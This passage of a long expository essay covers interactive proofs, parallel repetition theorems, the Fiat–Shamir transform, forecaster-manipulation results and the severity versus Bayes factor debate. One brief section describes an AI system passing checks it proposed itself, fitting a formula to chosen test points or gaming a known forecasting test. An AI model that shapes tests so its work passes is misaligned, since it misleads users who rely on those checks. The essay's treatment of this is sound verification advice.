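- If Bob always names Alice, each of his two possible bits leads to one guess about hers. That guess is right for only one of her bits, so at most two of the four pairs win.
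- If Alice always names Bob, the same argument applies.
- Otherwise, Bob names Alice for at most one of his bits, which wins for at most one pair, and Alice names Bob for at most one of hers, which also wins for at most one pair. The total is again at most two.

Choosing at random among strategies can't help, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it. The value is therefore 1/2.

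For two copies, Alice receives the bits x₁ and x₂ and Bob receives y₁ and y₂. Feige's strategy uses only x₁ and y₂:

| Copy | Alice's answer | Bob's answer | They win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Alice, x₁" | "Alice, y₂" | x₁ = y₂ |
| Second | "Bob, x₁" | "Bob, y₂" | x₁ = y₂ |

In the first copy, Bob guesses that Alice's bit equals his own bit from the second copy. In the second copy, Alice guesses that Bob's bit equals her own bit from the first. Both guesses are right exactly when these two bits are equal, so the players win both copies with probability 1/2. As with the safes, the strategy makes the wins coincide without making a win in either copy more likely.

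Goldreich's proof doesn't apply because his single prover sees every question and can choose the best answer to each copy separately. Alice and Bob each see only one question from each pair. Alice's bit in the second copy is independent of Bob's bit in the first, but she can still use it to coordinate with him.

Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Guess your neighbor's input*, worked out the value for more copies. For an even number n of copies, the value is exactly 2^(−n/2), which the players reach by using Feige's strategy on each pair. For three copies, a computer search over all strategies gave 5/16. Players using the best strategy win the first two copies less often than they would with Feige's, but whenever they win both, they also win the third.

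| Copies | Value | Value if errors multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| 20 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,576 |

Lance Fortnow had already found a game with a similar flaw in 1989. Holenstein's *Parallel repetition* gives a simplified version with a value of 2/3. The verifier picks one of the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) at random and gives each player one bit. If both have 0, exactly one of them must answer 1. If one has 1, the other must answer 0. With two copies, each player can answer each copy with the bit received in the other. Both copies then have the same winning condition, which holds for six of the nine possible combinations of pairs, so the players still win with probability 2/3.

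#### Raz's theorem

In 1996 Oleg Verbitsky proved that if the value of a game is below 1, the value of n parallel copies tends to zero as n grows. *On Fortification of Projection Games* (2015) calls this the first non-trivial upper bound. Ran Raz then proved a much stronger theorem, which he published in full in 1998. For every two-player game with a value below 1, there is a constant α > 0 such that the players win n parallel copies with probability at most 2^(−αn). The verifier can therefore make the error as small as it likes by using enough copies.

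In general, the constant α depends on the value of one copy of the game and on the number of possible answers. Feige's game has α = 1/2, whereas multiplying the errors would give α = 1. Pietrzak and Wikström note that the dependence on message length is unavoidable. They found the 1997 argument unconvincing because it uses growing messages, and repetition can fail to reduce the error even in two-prover proofs if the messages are allowed to grow.

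Raz later showed that α can be far smaller than one would hope, even with only two possible answers. In his example, the players claim to have coloured m points on a circle black or white so that neighbours have different colours. This is impossible if m is odd. The verifier gives Alice a random point and gives Bob either the same point or the next one clockwise, with equal probability. To pass, the players must name the same colour if they got the same point and different colours if they got neighbours.

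There are 2m equally likely pairs of questions. The players' best plan is to agree on a colouring that alternates around the circle except that two neighbours share a colour. They then lose on only one pair, so the value is 1 − 1/(2m). They can't win on every pair, because then Alice's and Bob's colours would match at every point and alternate all the way round an odd circle, which is impossible.

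With m = 101, the value is 201/202, or about 0.995. If errors multiplied, 140 copies would bring the value below 1/2, and the number of copies needed would be proportional to m. Raz showed that when the copies are played in parallel, the number needed is proportional to m², which for m = 101 means on the order of 10,000 copies.

The players achieve this by making their losses coincide. Alice's n questions can be represented as a point in n-dimensional space, with Bob's questions as a point nearby. The flaws in their colourings form walls in this space, and the players lose if their points lie on opposite sides of a wall. If they play each copy separately, the walls are flat, with one set for each copy, and the chance of a loss grows like n/m. But if they let the position of the flaw in each copy depend on their questions in the others, the walls can bend into rounded cells, like the bubbles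 in a foam, which have less surface area. The chance of a loss then grows only like √n/m, so it stays small until n is close to m². Mittal (2025), in *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics*, lists the geometry of foams among the fields where work on parallel repetition has been applied.

### Three or more provers

No one has extended Raz's theorem to all games with three or more players. The only known bound that covers all of these games comes from extending Verbitsky's method, which turns the game into a question about patterns in lists.

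Suppose a game has q equally likely question sets, each containing one question for every player. In n parallel copies, the verifier's questions form a list of n question sets. A combinatorial line is a group of q such lists. In one or more positions, the first list has question set 1, the second has question set 2, and so on, and in any remaining positions all the lists agree. With q = 3 and n = 2, for example, the lists (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2) form a line, as do (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

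If the players had a strategy that won all n copies on every list in some line, they could win a single copy every time. Each player would put their own question in all the changing positions, fill in the fixed positions as agreed beforehand, and give the strategy's answer for one of the changing positions. So if the value of one copy is below 1, the lists on which the players win all n copies never contain a whole line. By the density Hales–Jewett theorem, the largest share of lists that contains no line tends to zero as n grows, so the value of the n-copy game does too.

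The best bound this gives for all games falls like 1/α(n), where α(n) is an inverse Ackermann function. The usual version of that function stays below 5 for any number of copies anyone could run, so the bound is useless in practice. Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Mittal shows that if infinitely many answers are allowed, some games have a value exactly equal to the largest share of lists that contains no complete line. The lists in which question set 1 appears a fixed number of times contain no complete line, because that number changes along every line. If the number is about n/q, these lists make up a share proportional to 1/√n, so the value of these games can't fall exponentially. Any exponential bound for all games must therefore depend on the number of possible answers, as Raz's does.

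Researchers have found better bounds for some types of games, and *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (2025) describes two such bounds. A game is connected if the verifier can get from any possible question set to any other by changing one player's question at a time, passing only through possible question sets. The value of a connected game falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, n. For games with three players and one-bit questions, the value falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n.

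Among games with one-bit questions, the GHZ game has attracted particular attention. The verifier picks 000, 011, 101 or 110 at random and gives one bit to each of three players, who each answer with a bit. The players win if their answers contain an even number of 1s when the questions were 000, and an odd number otherwise. They can win three of the four cases by always answering 1. They can't win all four, because each player's answer to each question counts in exactly two cases, so the total number of 1s over the four cases is even. Winning all four would require one even number and three odd numbers, which have an odd sum. The game is not connected, since changing one bit of a possible question set never gives another.

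In October 2026 Braverman and Minzer proved that the value falls exponentially for this game and every other XOR game, in which the answers are numbers modulo a prime and the verifier checks only their sum. If an XOR game with any number of players has a value below 1, its value for n copies is at most (1 − c)ⁿ for some constant c > 0. They first convert the game into one with twice as many players. They then use a sequence of simple inequalities to show that the new game has no perfect strategy, and the same inequalities applied to n copies give the exponential bound.

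| Provers | Type of game | Value of n copies when one copy's value is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | any | exactly the nth power of one copy's value |
| Two | any | falls exponentially, sometimes very slowly |
| Three or more | connected | falls exponentially |
| Three or more | XOR | falls exponentially |
| Three | one-bit questions | falls at least as fast as a power of 1/n |
| Three or more | any | tends to zero, with no useful rate known |

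### What the provers may share

The players in all these games may agree on a strategy beforehand, and the value is their probability of winning with the best one. Mittal notes that shared random numbers don't raise the value, because the players can do equally well by fixing the most favourable numbers in advance. These theorems therefore cover two copies of the same AI model. Their common training acts as a strategy agreed in advance, however well it suits the game.

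The verifier still has to choose a suitable game. Suppose it asks two copies of a model the same question and accepts when they agree. Two players who have agreed on a false answer will always pass, so the game's value is 1 and repetition can't reduce it. In Raz's game, by contrast, the players can't agree on a good colouring because none exists.

The verifier must prevent the provers from communicating between receiving their questions and answering them. If it runs the copies one after another, the provers may talk between runs. The error bound for a single run already covers any information they share before receiving their questions, so k sequential runs have an error of at most εᵏ with several provers too.

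Quantum physics complicates this slightly, because players can share entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in ways that no prior agreement can reproduce. Schmidt and colleagues showed that such players can win one copy of Feige's game with probability up to 9/16, although researchers had conjectured that entanglement would make no difference. For two copies, the best probability is still 1/2. Entanglement doesn't let the players send messages, but a verifier who relies on the game's value has to use the value for entangled players or make sure that the players share no entangled particles.

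#### How much communication is too much

Repetition still reduces the error exponentially if the two players communicate a little. Suppose they exchange at most c bits while playing n copies and win with probability p. They could instead use shared random numbers to guess the conversation beforehand, and they would guess right with probability at least 2^(−c). They would then win without talking with probability at least p × 2^(−c). Raz's theorem limits the probability of winning without talking to 2^(−αn), so p is at most 2^(c−αn), which is still exponentially small if c is well below αn.

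This argument usually allows less than one bit per copy, because α is below 1 whenever the players can win one copy more than half the time. Suruga used ChatGPT to find the exact limit for two-player games in which every pair of questions has a winning pair of answers (*The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition*, November 2026). The limit is the game's zero-error information complexity, which is the least information that the players must reveal to each other about their questions, on average, to win one copy every time. As n grows, the chance of winning all n copies falls exponentially at any fixed rate of communication per copy below this limit, and can approach 1 at any fixed rate above it.

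For Feige's game the limit is exactly one bit per copy. With that much information the players can win every copy, however many there are, because Alice can send Bob her bit for each copy and both can then name it. Less isn't enough to guarantee a win. If a conversation left both players' bits undetermined, all four pairs would still be possible, and no strategy wins on all four, so the conversation must always reveal at least one of the bits completely. Since α = 1/2 for this game, the guessing argument protects the verifier only below half a bit per copy, but Suruga's theorem extends the protection to any fixed rate below one bit.

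## Tests that the prover can foresee or choose

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the prover commits to a claim before the verifier draws its coins. Knowing the coins in advance can let the prover choose a false claim that is certain to pass. Freivalds' test, for example, compares Cr with A(Br) for a random column r. In the earlier example, the true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover learns that r will be (3, 5). It adds 5 to the first entry of the top row and subtracts 3 from the second, which gives (24, 19). The changes cancel because 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0, so the top entry of Cr is still 167 and the false product passes.

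A prover who knows the columns in advance can pass many checks with a false product. To pass k known columns, the prover needs to change a row of the true product by n amounts that give zero when multiplied by each column. These conditions are k linear equations in n unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution when k is less than n. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, a prover who knows 999 columns in advance can therefore pass all 999 checks with a false product. Ten random columns of zeros and ones that the prover doesn't know in advance would catch the same product with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

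Under the soundness bound, each false claim is accepted for only a small share of coin outcomes, but for each coin outcome there can still be a false claim that passes. With 2 × 2 matrices modulo 101, any one false C passes for at most 1 in 101 choices of r, but for each r at least 10,200 false matrices pass. A prover who sees r first can pick one of them, and its passing then has a severity of zero.

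### Public and private coins

The verifier's coins can be public as long as it draws them after the prover has sent the message they test. In the sum-check example, the prover had already sent its false polynomial, 4X, when the verifier announced the random number 7. If the prover had known the number beforehand, it would have sent 34X + 86. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the false claim requires, and its value at 7 is 21, the same as the true polynomial's, so the prover could have answered truthfully from then on. The verifier must therefore draw each new number only after it receives the corresponding polynomial.

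The burger test works only if Victor hides his coin until Peggy replies. But in 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any interactive proof with private coins can be replaced by one with public coins and at most two more rounds. *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2016) interprets this to mean that the verifier can replace clever questions that hide a secret with random questions that hide nothing.

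In the public-coin version, the prover instead claims that many of the possible private coin sequences would have made the original verifier accept. Suppose there are 1,000 such sequences if the original claim is true and at most 500 if it is false. The verifier announces a random rule that sorts all possible sequences into 4,000 bins, picks one bin at random, and asks for an accepting sequence from it. Five hundred sequences fill at most 500 bins, so a dishonest prover succeeds at most 12.5% of the time. A thousand sequences typically fill about 885 bins, so an honest prover succeeds about 22% of the time, and repeating the test widens the gap. The prover sees every coin, but the claim determined which sequences count before the verifier chose the sorting rule.

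Using Goldwasser and Sipser's method for this conversion can increase the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor, according to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*.

### Replacing the coins with a hash

A verifier with public coins does little but toss them during the conversation. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the tosses with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any message into a random-looking number of fixed length. The prover hashes the claim and its own messages so far, and uses the result as the verifier's next question. In Freivalds' test, r would be a hash of A, B and C. The prover can then write out the whole conversation alone, and anyone can check it later.

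The standard proof that this is safe treats the hash as a truly random function that everyone can query. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) therefore calculates the probability of a false acceptance over both the random choice of that function and the verifier's own coin flips.

Even with a perfect hash, the prover can try a false C, see that it fails, change one entry and hash again without anyone else learning of the failure. If each attempt passes with probability ε, at least one of 1/ε attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/ε). For small ε this is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63.

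| Chance that one attempt passes | Attempts for a 63% chance | Time at a billion attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 1,024 | one microsecond |
| 2⁻⁶¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73 years |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

A soundness error of 2⁻⁶¹ is small enough when a live verifier allows only one attempt. If a hash supplies the challenges instead, the prover can keep trying, and a thousand computers would have a 63% chance of finding a false proof within a month. *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2019) notes that it may be unavoidable for the chance of success to grow with the number of hash evaluations, and requires only that it grow no faster than some fixed power of that number. For provers with quantum computers, the paper's bound grows with the square of the number.

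Retrying also reverses some of the advice about repetition. In one kind of protocol, the prover sends a message, the verifier tosses one coin, and a liar's message can be right for only one of the two results. Against a live verifier, 20 runs in a row have an error of about one in a million. If a hash supplies the coins one at a time, the liar can retry the first run until it passes, then the second, and so on. Each run takes two attempts on average, so about 40 hashes are enough. If one hash supplies all 20 coins, the liar has to get them all right in the same attempt, which takes about a million attempts.

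Real hash functions are fixed programs, not random functions. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that a standard protocol for checking computations loses its soundness under the Fiat–Shamir method, whichever hash function it uses. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends this result to protocols in which a program generates the statement to be proved. The remedy is to derive the first question from the finished statement, not from the program that generates it, so that the claim again comes before the challenge.

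### Hunting for a result

Statisticians face the same problem when researchers choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effects" for ways of choosing data, hypotheses or test criteria that violate or seriously alter the severity requirement, or make it impossible to assess.

*How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) describes a hypothetical study that compares breast-fed adolescents with others. The researchers test 20 factors, such as blood pressure, diabetes and psychological problems, each at the 5% level, and report only the one with the most significant difference. If feeding makes no difference to any of the factors and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one test finds a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The severity of the reported finding is therefore about 0.36, although it would have been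 0.95 if the researchers had chosen that factor beforehand and tested nothing else. The 0.64 is close to the prover's 0.63 because both come from 1/ε attempts that each succeed with probability ε, where ε is 1/20 in this study.

Mayo mentions a common correction, the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, testing each factor at 0.25% keeps the chance of any false success to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. But a reader who sees only the published test can't make this correction, because they don't know there were 20.

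Mayo holds that data used to construct a hypothesis can also support it, which some philosophers deny. In an example from Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, Marsha measures her desk and infers that it is 150 centimetres long, give or take one. She uses the same reading to form the hypothesis and to support it, so the two were bound to fit. Hitchcock and Sober argued that the severity criterion would either wrongly rule out her inference or fail to rule out hunting. Mayo replies that they have confused the probability that Marsha's procedure produces a hypothesis that fits, which is one, with the probability that it produces a false hypothesis, which is very low, and that severity depends only on the second.

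The opposite case is a theorist who explains away every awkward result with a new auxiliary assumption. This also always produces a fit, but it can never show that the theory is false, so the fit is no evidence for the theory.

Marsha's example shows that a claim can pass a severe test even if it was chosen after the test. Her way of choosing a claim is known, and it rarely leads to a false one. A soundness bound has to cover provers who choose their claims in any way, including by working backwards from r, so the verifier has to make the prover fix the claim before seeing r.

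### Forecasters who know the test

A weather forecaster must announce the chance of rain before anyone sees the weather, so the order of events seems right. Yet a forecaster who knows the test can often pass it while knowing nothing about the weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example. The tester compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. The forecaster keeps a running total of the differences, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0:

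- If the total is zero, forecast 50%.
- If it is negative, forecast 100%.
- If it is positive, forecast 0%.

From the end of the first day, the total is always either 0.5 or −0.5. After 100 days, the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by exactly half a percentage point, whatever the weather.

A stricter test is calibration, which requires that it rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for other forecasts. No fixed rule can guarantee this, because it might rain exactly on the days when the rule gives a chance below 50%. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) describes stricter versions that require calibration separately on odd days, prime-numbered days and so on. A forecaster can satisfy an infinite list of such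 requirements in the long run.

#### Sandroni's theorem

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem isn't specific to calibration. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- The test ends after a fixed number of days and uses only the forecasts and the weather.
- Whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who announces them passes with probability at least 1 − β.
- The ignorant forecaster knows the test, can randomise, and has unlimited computing power.

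The ignorant forecaster can then also pass with probability at least 1 − β, on every sequence of weather.

If a test covers only one day and may reject a correct forecast with probability at most β = 0.05, the tester can reject after rain only if the forecast chance of rain was 5% or less, and after a dry day only if it was 95% or more. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore always pass by saying 50%.

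Longer tests can catch someone who says 50% every day. For instance, a test could reject that forecast if it rains ten days running, which has a probability of 1/1,024 if the forecast is right. The general proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the weather. If Nature had to announce the probabilities it was using, the forecaster could repeat them and pass with probability at least 1 − β. By the minimax theorem, moving second gives no advantage in a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − β even without the announcement.

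In the terms of interactive proofs, the claim being tested is that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Completeness is at least 1 − β, and by Sandroni's theorem, so is the soundness error. If informed forecasters are guaranteed to pass with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed severity of a pass is at most 0.05.

Hiding the test doesn't help the tester much. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a tester who picks a test at random still faces the same problem, as long as the forecaster knows the odds of each test. Victor's hidden coin defeats Peggy because no mixture of false claims about the burgers makes a true one. But a forecaster who is unsure which of two sets of probabilities governs the weather can announce their average, which is also a possible set of probabilities, so the test has to accept it if it is true. Foster and Vohra suggest that this is the deeper reason for the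 result. The tester gains something if the forecaster can't guess the odds, because no single strategy passes every reasonable test.

#### Tests without a deadline

Olszewski and Sandroni remove the deadline. Their test may reject on any day and never has to accept, so the tester can collect data for as long as she likes. They still assume that the forecaster knows the test and that the test rejects the true probabilities with probability at most β. They also assume that a rejection depends only on the weather so far and the forecasts actually made. An ignorant forecaster can then avoid rejection forever with probability as close to 1 − β as desired.

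The last assumption is essential. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg, and later Olszewski and Sandroni, found tests that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, but they require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory on the first day. The theory must give a forecast for every possible history, including those that never happen, so it commits the forecaster to far more than daily forecasts would. Such tests may be of little practical use, since they can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

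The tester can also avoid the theorem by ruling out some theories in advance. If everyone knows that the daily chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%, the theorem no longer applies, because the average of 10% and 90% is not an allowed forecast. But the tester must already know this about the weather.

A tester can also compare several forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify which one does. If neither knows them, the comparison may still produce a winner, so it supports only the claim that one forecaster is better than the other.

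### Forecasters with limited computing power

Sandroni proved that a successful strategy exists, but finding it may take enormous computation. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) describe a test that runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster can pass it reliably only by solving very hard computational problems.

An easier test in the 2006 version of their paper uses factoring. The tester reads the sequence of wet and dry days as binary digits, which may encode a number m followed by its prime factors. The test rejects only if the digits give the correct factors and the forecaster, having seen m, gave those factors a probability below β.

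A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because failing requires an event whose true probability is below β. Suppose the weather sequence always encodes the correct factors of m. An ignorant forecaster who passes must give those factors a probability of at least β after seeing m. Anyone could then factor m by drawing possible continuations from the forecasts and multiplying the numbers to check them. With β = 0.05, 59 draws would find the factors with about 95% probability. If no efficient algorithm can factor large numbers, no efficient forecaster can pass this test on every sequence.

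Nature can produce such sequences without being good at factoring. It can choose two large primes first and then multiply them, just as Victor chooses the burger before he asks which one it was.

Fortnow and Vohra's stronger test replaces the factors with a conversation between a prover and a verifier, using Shamir's protocol for problems in PSPACE. To pass reliably, the forecaster must predict what a successful prover would say, and anyone could use those predictions to play the prover. An ignorant forecaster who passes can therefore solve any problem in PSPACE.

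The ignorant strategy fails these tests only on some sequences. Real weather almost never encodes a factorisation, so in practice nearly everyone would pass the factoring test.

| Result | What the test may use | Forecaster's computing power | Can an ignorant forecaster pass reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | actual forecasts and weather, for a fixed number of days | unlimited | yes, every such test |
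| Olszewski and Sandroni | actual forecasts and weather, with no deadline | unlimited | yes, every such test |
| Dekel and Feinberg | a complete theory and the weather, with no deadline | unlimited | not every test |
| Fortnow and Vohra | actual forecasts and weather, for a fixed number of days | limited | not every test, if factoring is hard |

All four results concern tests that accept the true probabilities with high probability, whatever they are.

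### When an AI system proposes the test

Suppose an AI system supplies a formula for correcting a thermometer between 0 and 100 degrees, and suggests checking it at 20, 40 and 60 degrees. The formula might differ from the right one by 0.0001 × (T − 20)(T − 40)(T − 60), where T is the temperature. It would be exactly right at all three temperatures but wrong by 4.8 degrees at 80. The system may simply have fitted the formula to data from those three temperatures, without trying to deceive anyone.

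The user can keep the experiment but should choose the temperatures at random, after the system has written down the formula. This formula is off by more than 0.1 degrees over about 90% of the range. If the user has a reference thermometer accurate enough to detect that, a test at one random temperature will expose the error about 90% of the time, and tests at two will expose it about 99% of the time.

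If the formula fails and the system revises it, the user needs to draw new temperatures, because the system can fit the revision to the old ones. The user also has to count the revisions, because if a wrong formula passes each check with probability at most 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong versions passes is up to 20%. Checks that the system ran privately before it proposed the formula don't count as evidence unless the user knows how many there were and how they all came out.

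When the system's answer is a probability, testing on fresh data may not be enough, because a system can do well on a known test by using a strategy for passing it. The user can ask for forecasts under conditions that may never arise, or compare the system with a rival on the same questions. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test, and a large AI system is usually far more complicated than the test its user plans to use.

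## What a passed test justifies believing

Soundness error is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes. Someone who has just accepted a claim usually wants to know the probability that it is false, which is a different quantity and can be much larger.

Suppose a verifier tests 12,800 claims, of which 1% are true. Each claim goes through seven rounds. A false claim passes each round with probability 1/2, and a true one always passes. All 128 true claims pass all seven rounds, along with about 12,672/128 = 99 of the false ones. So 128 of the 227 accepted claims are true, or 56%. Each false claim had less than a 1% chance of being accepted, yet 44% of the accepted claims are false, because false claims were 99 times as common among the claims tested.

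The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a share p of claims are true, true claims pass with probability c, and false ones pass with probability f, then accepted claims are true and false in the ratio pc to (1 − p)f. Therefore

posterior odds = prior odds × completeness / (pass probability if false),

where "prior" means before the test and "posterior" means after a pass. In the example, 1/99 × 128 is about 1.29, which corresponds to 56%. The verifier rarely knows f, but f is at most ε, so putting ε in its place gives a lower bound on the posterior odds.

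| Share of claims that are true | True among those passing 7 rounds | 14 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 100 | 56% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 62% | 99.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1.6% | 51% |

Any claim that passes seven rounds has passed a test with a severity of at least 0.992, whatever its prior probability. Extra rounds quickly make up for a low prior, because each round passed doubles the odds that the claim is true. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% takes 14 rounds, and raising it from one in a million to 99% takes 27.

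The verifier's coin flips determine the soundness error ε but not the prior, which a prover can influence. If a prover submits a thousand false claims for every true one, about eight in nine of the claims that pass seven rounds will be false.

For a single mathematical claim, the prior can only be a degree of belief. Easwaran (2008) points out in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that standard probability theory has trouble with such degrees of belief, because it requires people to be at least as confident of a theorem as of the axioms that imply it. Nobody who trusts the axioms could then rationally wonder whether a large number is prime. He describes two partial repairs. One treats each statement as a unit and ignores its logical structure, and the other assigns probabilities only to statements that a person can grasp.

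Mayo intends severity to measure how well someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A claim can be very probable without having been probed. If one of a million lottery tickets wins, "this ticket lost" has a probability of 0.999999, but someone who knows only the odds would have believed the same of the winning ticket, so the belief has passed no test. Easwaran uses this contrast to explain why a good randomised test gives more than a high probability, since its result also depends on whether the claim is true.

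Philosophers who study knowledge have terms for both properties. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if the person could not easily have been wrong. In *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested*, Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022) argue that these two conditions on knowledge work together, although philosophers usually treat them as rivals. On their account, a belief is warranted only if the evidence rules out the relevant ways of being wrong. Safety helps determine which ways are relevant, and sensitivity describes what it takes to rule one out. They interpret severe testing within this framework, and Mayo called their paper "illuminating" in *Sensitivity and Severity* (2023).

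In these terms, a small soundness error makes a verifier's belief sensitive. In the first example, beliefs in the claims that passed seven rounds were sensitive to within 1%, but hardly safe, since 44% of them were false. The lottery belief is insensitive, although it is almost certainly true.

### The dispute over Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Completeness divided by f is an example. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers criticize Mayo's account and try to rebuild severity from Bayes factors. Mayo replied in 2025.

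One of their complaints is that Mayo's definition doesn't require a hypothesis to make specific predictions. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another names the three days. Of the 2³⁰ possible patterns of wet and dry days in a 30-day month, 4,060 fit the first theory and only one fits the second, so a success for the second is far more impressive. Mayo answers that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that the test's error probabilities account for the risk. That answer works for this example, because if a coin toss decided each day's weather, the first theory would pass about 4 times in a million and the second about once in a billion, so a pass would be more severe for the second.

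Van Dongen and colleagues use an invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress to show how Bayes factors favor specific hypotheses that fit the data. The vague hypothesis is that treatment A succeeds at most half the time and treatment B at least half. The specific one puts A's success rate between 20% and 30% and B's between 70% and 80%. In the data, a quarter of the patients on A recover and three quarters on B. The Bayes factors compare each hypothesis with a model in which all pairs of success rates are equally likely.

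| Hypothesis | 4 patients per treatment | 20 patients per treatment | Highest possible Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Specific | 4.4 | 16.5 | 100 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from eight patients than the vague one gets from forty. But the figure of 16.5 comes from a comparison with an average over all pairs of rates, most of which fit the data badly. If A's true rate were 35%, which the specific hypothesis excludes, five recoveries among 20 patients would still have a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.20 if the rate were 25%, so the trial has done little to rule out 35%. Soundness error avoids this weakness because it is a maximum over the alternatives.

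The other main complaint is that severity ignores context. At Mayo's water plant, a mean reading of 152 degrees gives the claim "the true mean is above 153" a severity of only 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues object that the severity would be the same if the water were normally at 100 degrees instead of 150, although a reading of 152 would then obviously call for action. Mayo replies that anyone who infers a mean above 153 from such a reading is following a procedure that would be wrong 84% of the time if the mean were 153. Finding that 153 fits better than 100 doesn't change this, because other values fit better still. A reading of 152 is about 4.5 times as probable under a mean of 153 as under 150, which counts as moderate evidence on the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, but it is even more probable under a mean of 152. Their example gives a good reason to act, since water at 152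 degrees is dangerously close to the limit, but it doesn't give evidence that the water has passed the limit.

Mayo's "fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism" is the mistake of treating a hypothesis as well supported because it beats one rival, when the two don't cover all the possibilities. Observing one white swan gives "90% of swans are white" an infinite Bayes factor over "all swans are black", but does almost nothing to rule out that 30% or 60% are white.

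Mayo's second objection is that Bayes factors do not account for how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis, so hunting through the data can produce a large Bayes factor for a spurious effect. A Bayesian can respond by giving such a hypothesis a low prior. Mayo replies that the hypothesis may be plausible, and that the problem is the method, which could not have exposed errors in the hypothesis.

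Van Dongen and colleagues do want to control errors. They propose that there is evidence for a claim if its Bayes factor passes a threshold and the experiment was unlikely to produce misleading evidence for the claim had its competitor been true. A researcher can calculate the probability of misleading evidence beforehand. In their example, a comparison of two groups of 36 people wrongly favours "no effect" 9.6% of the time when there is a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations. It gives no clear answer 55% of the time. With 190 people per group, these figures fall to 0.2% and 1%.

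However, they also accept that once the data are in, the severity of the test doesn't change the Bayesian assessment. Mayo points out that the two positions conflict, because if the Bayes factor contains all the evidence, a second condition can't be necessary for having evidence. One way to resolve the conflict is to follow the statistician Richard Royall, who held that the chance of misleading evidence matters for planning a study but not for interpreting its results. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that severity affects what the data support.

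An interactive proof removes much of this disagreement. The claim is either true or false, so no neglected third hypothesis can fit the data better. A Bayesian would still have to average the probability of acceptance over the false claims and dishonest provers that the verifier might face, but each of those probabilities is at most ε, so the average is too. Acceptance therefore has a Bayes factor of at least c/ε whatever weights the Bayesian chooses, as long as true claims come with honest provers. The same bound gives a severity of at least 1 − ε.

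The case favours Mayo on how people choose claims, because f depends on the whole procedure, including whether the prover fixed the claim before seeing the coins. If the prover saw them first, f may be 1, and a Bayes factor of 128 calculated from seven passes would be wrong. The case favours the Bayesians on what to believe after the test, because no severity figure distinguishes the rows of the first table, where the share of true claims after seven rounds ranges from 99% to 0.01%.

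Severity and the Bayes factor can still differ when the result is a score, the number of rounds passed. Passing 18 of 20 rounds gives a severity of at least 0.9998 by Mayo's second condition alone. But if an honest prover with a true claim never fails a round, two failures have zero probability under the claim, so the Bayes factor is zero. Mayo's first condition, that the result must agree with the claim, has to exclude this case. If honest provers instead pass 95% of rounds, the Bayes factor is at least 1.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 1,040, and the result is strong evidence by both measures.

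### Should mathematicians accept probabilistic proofs?

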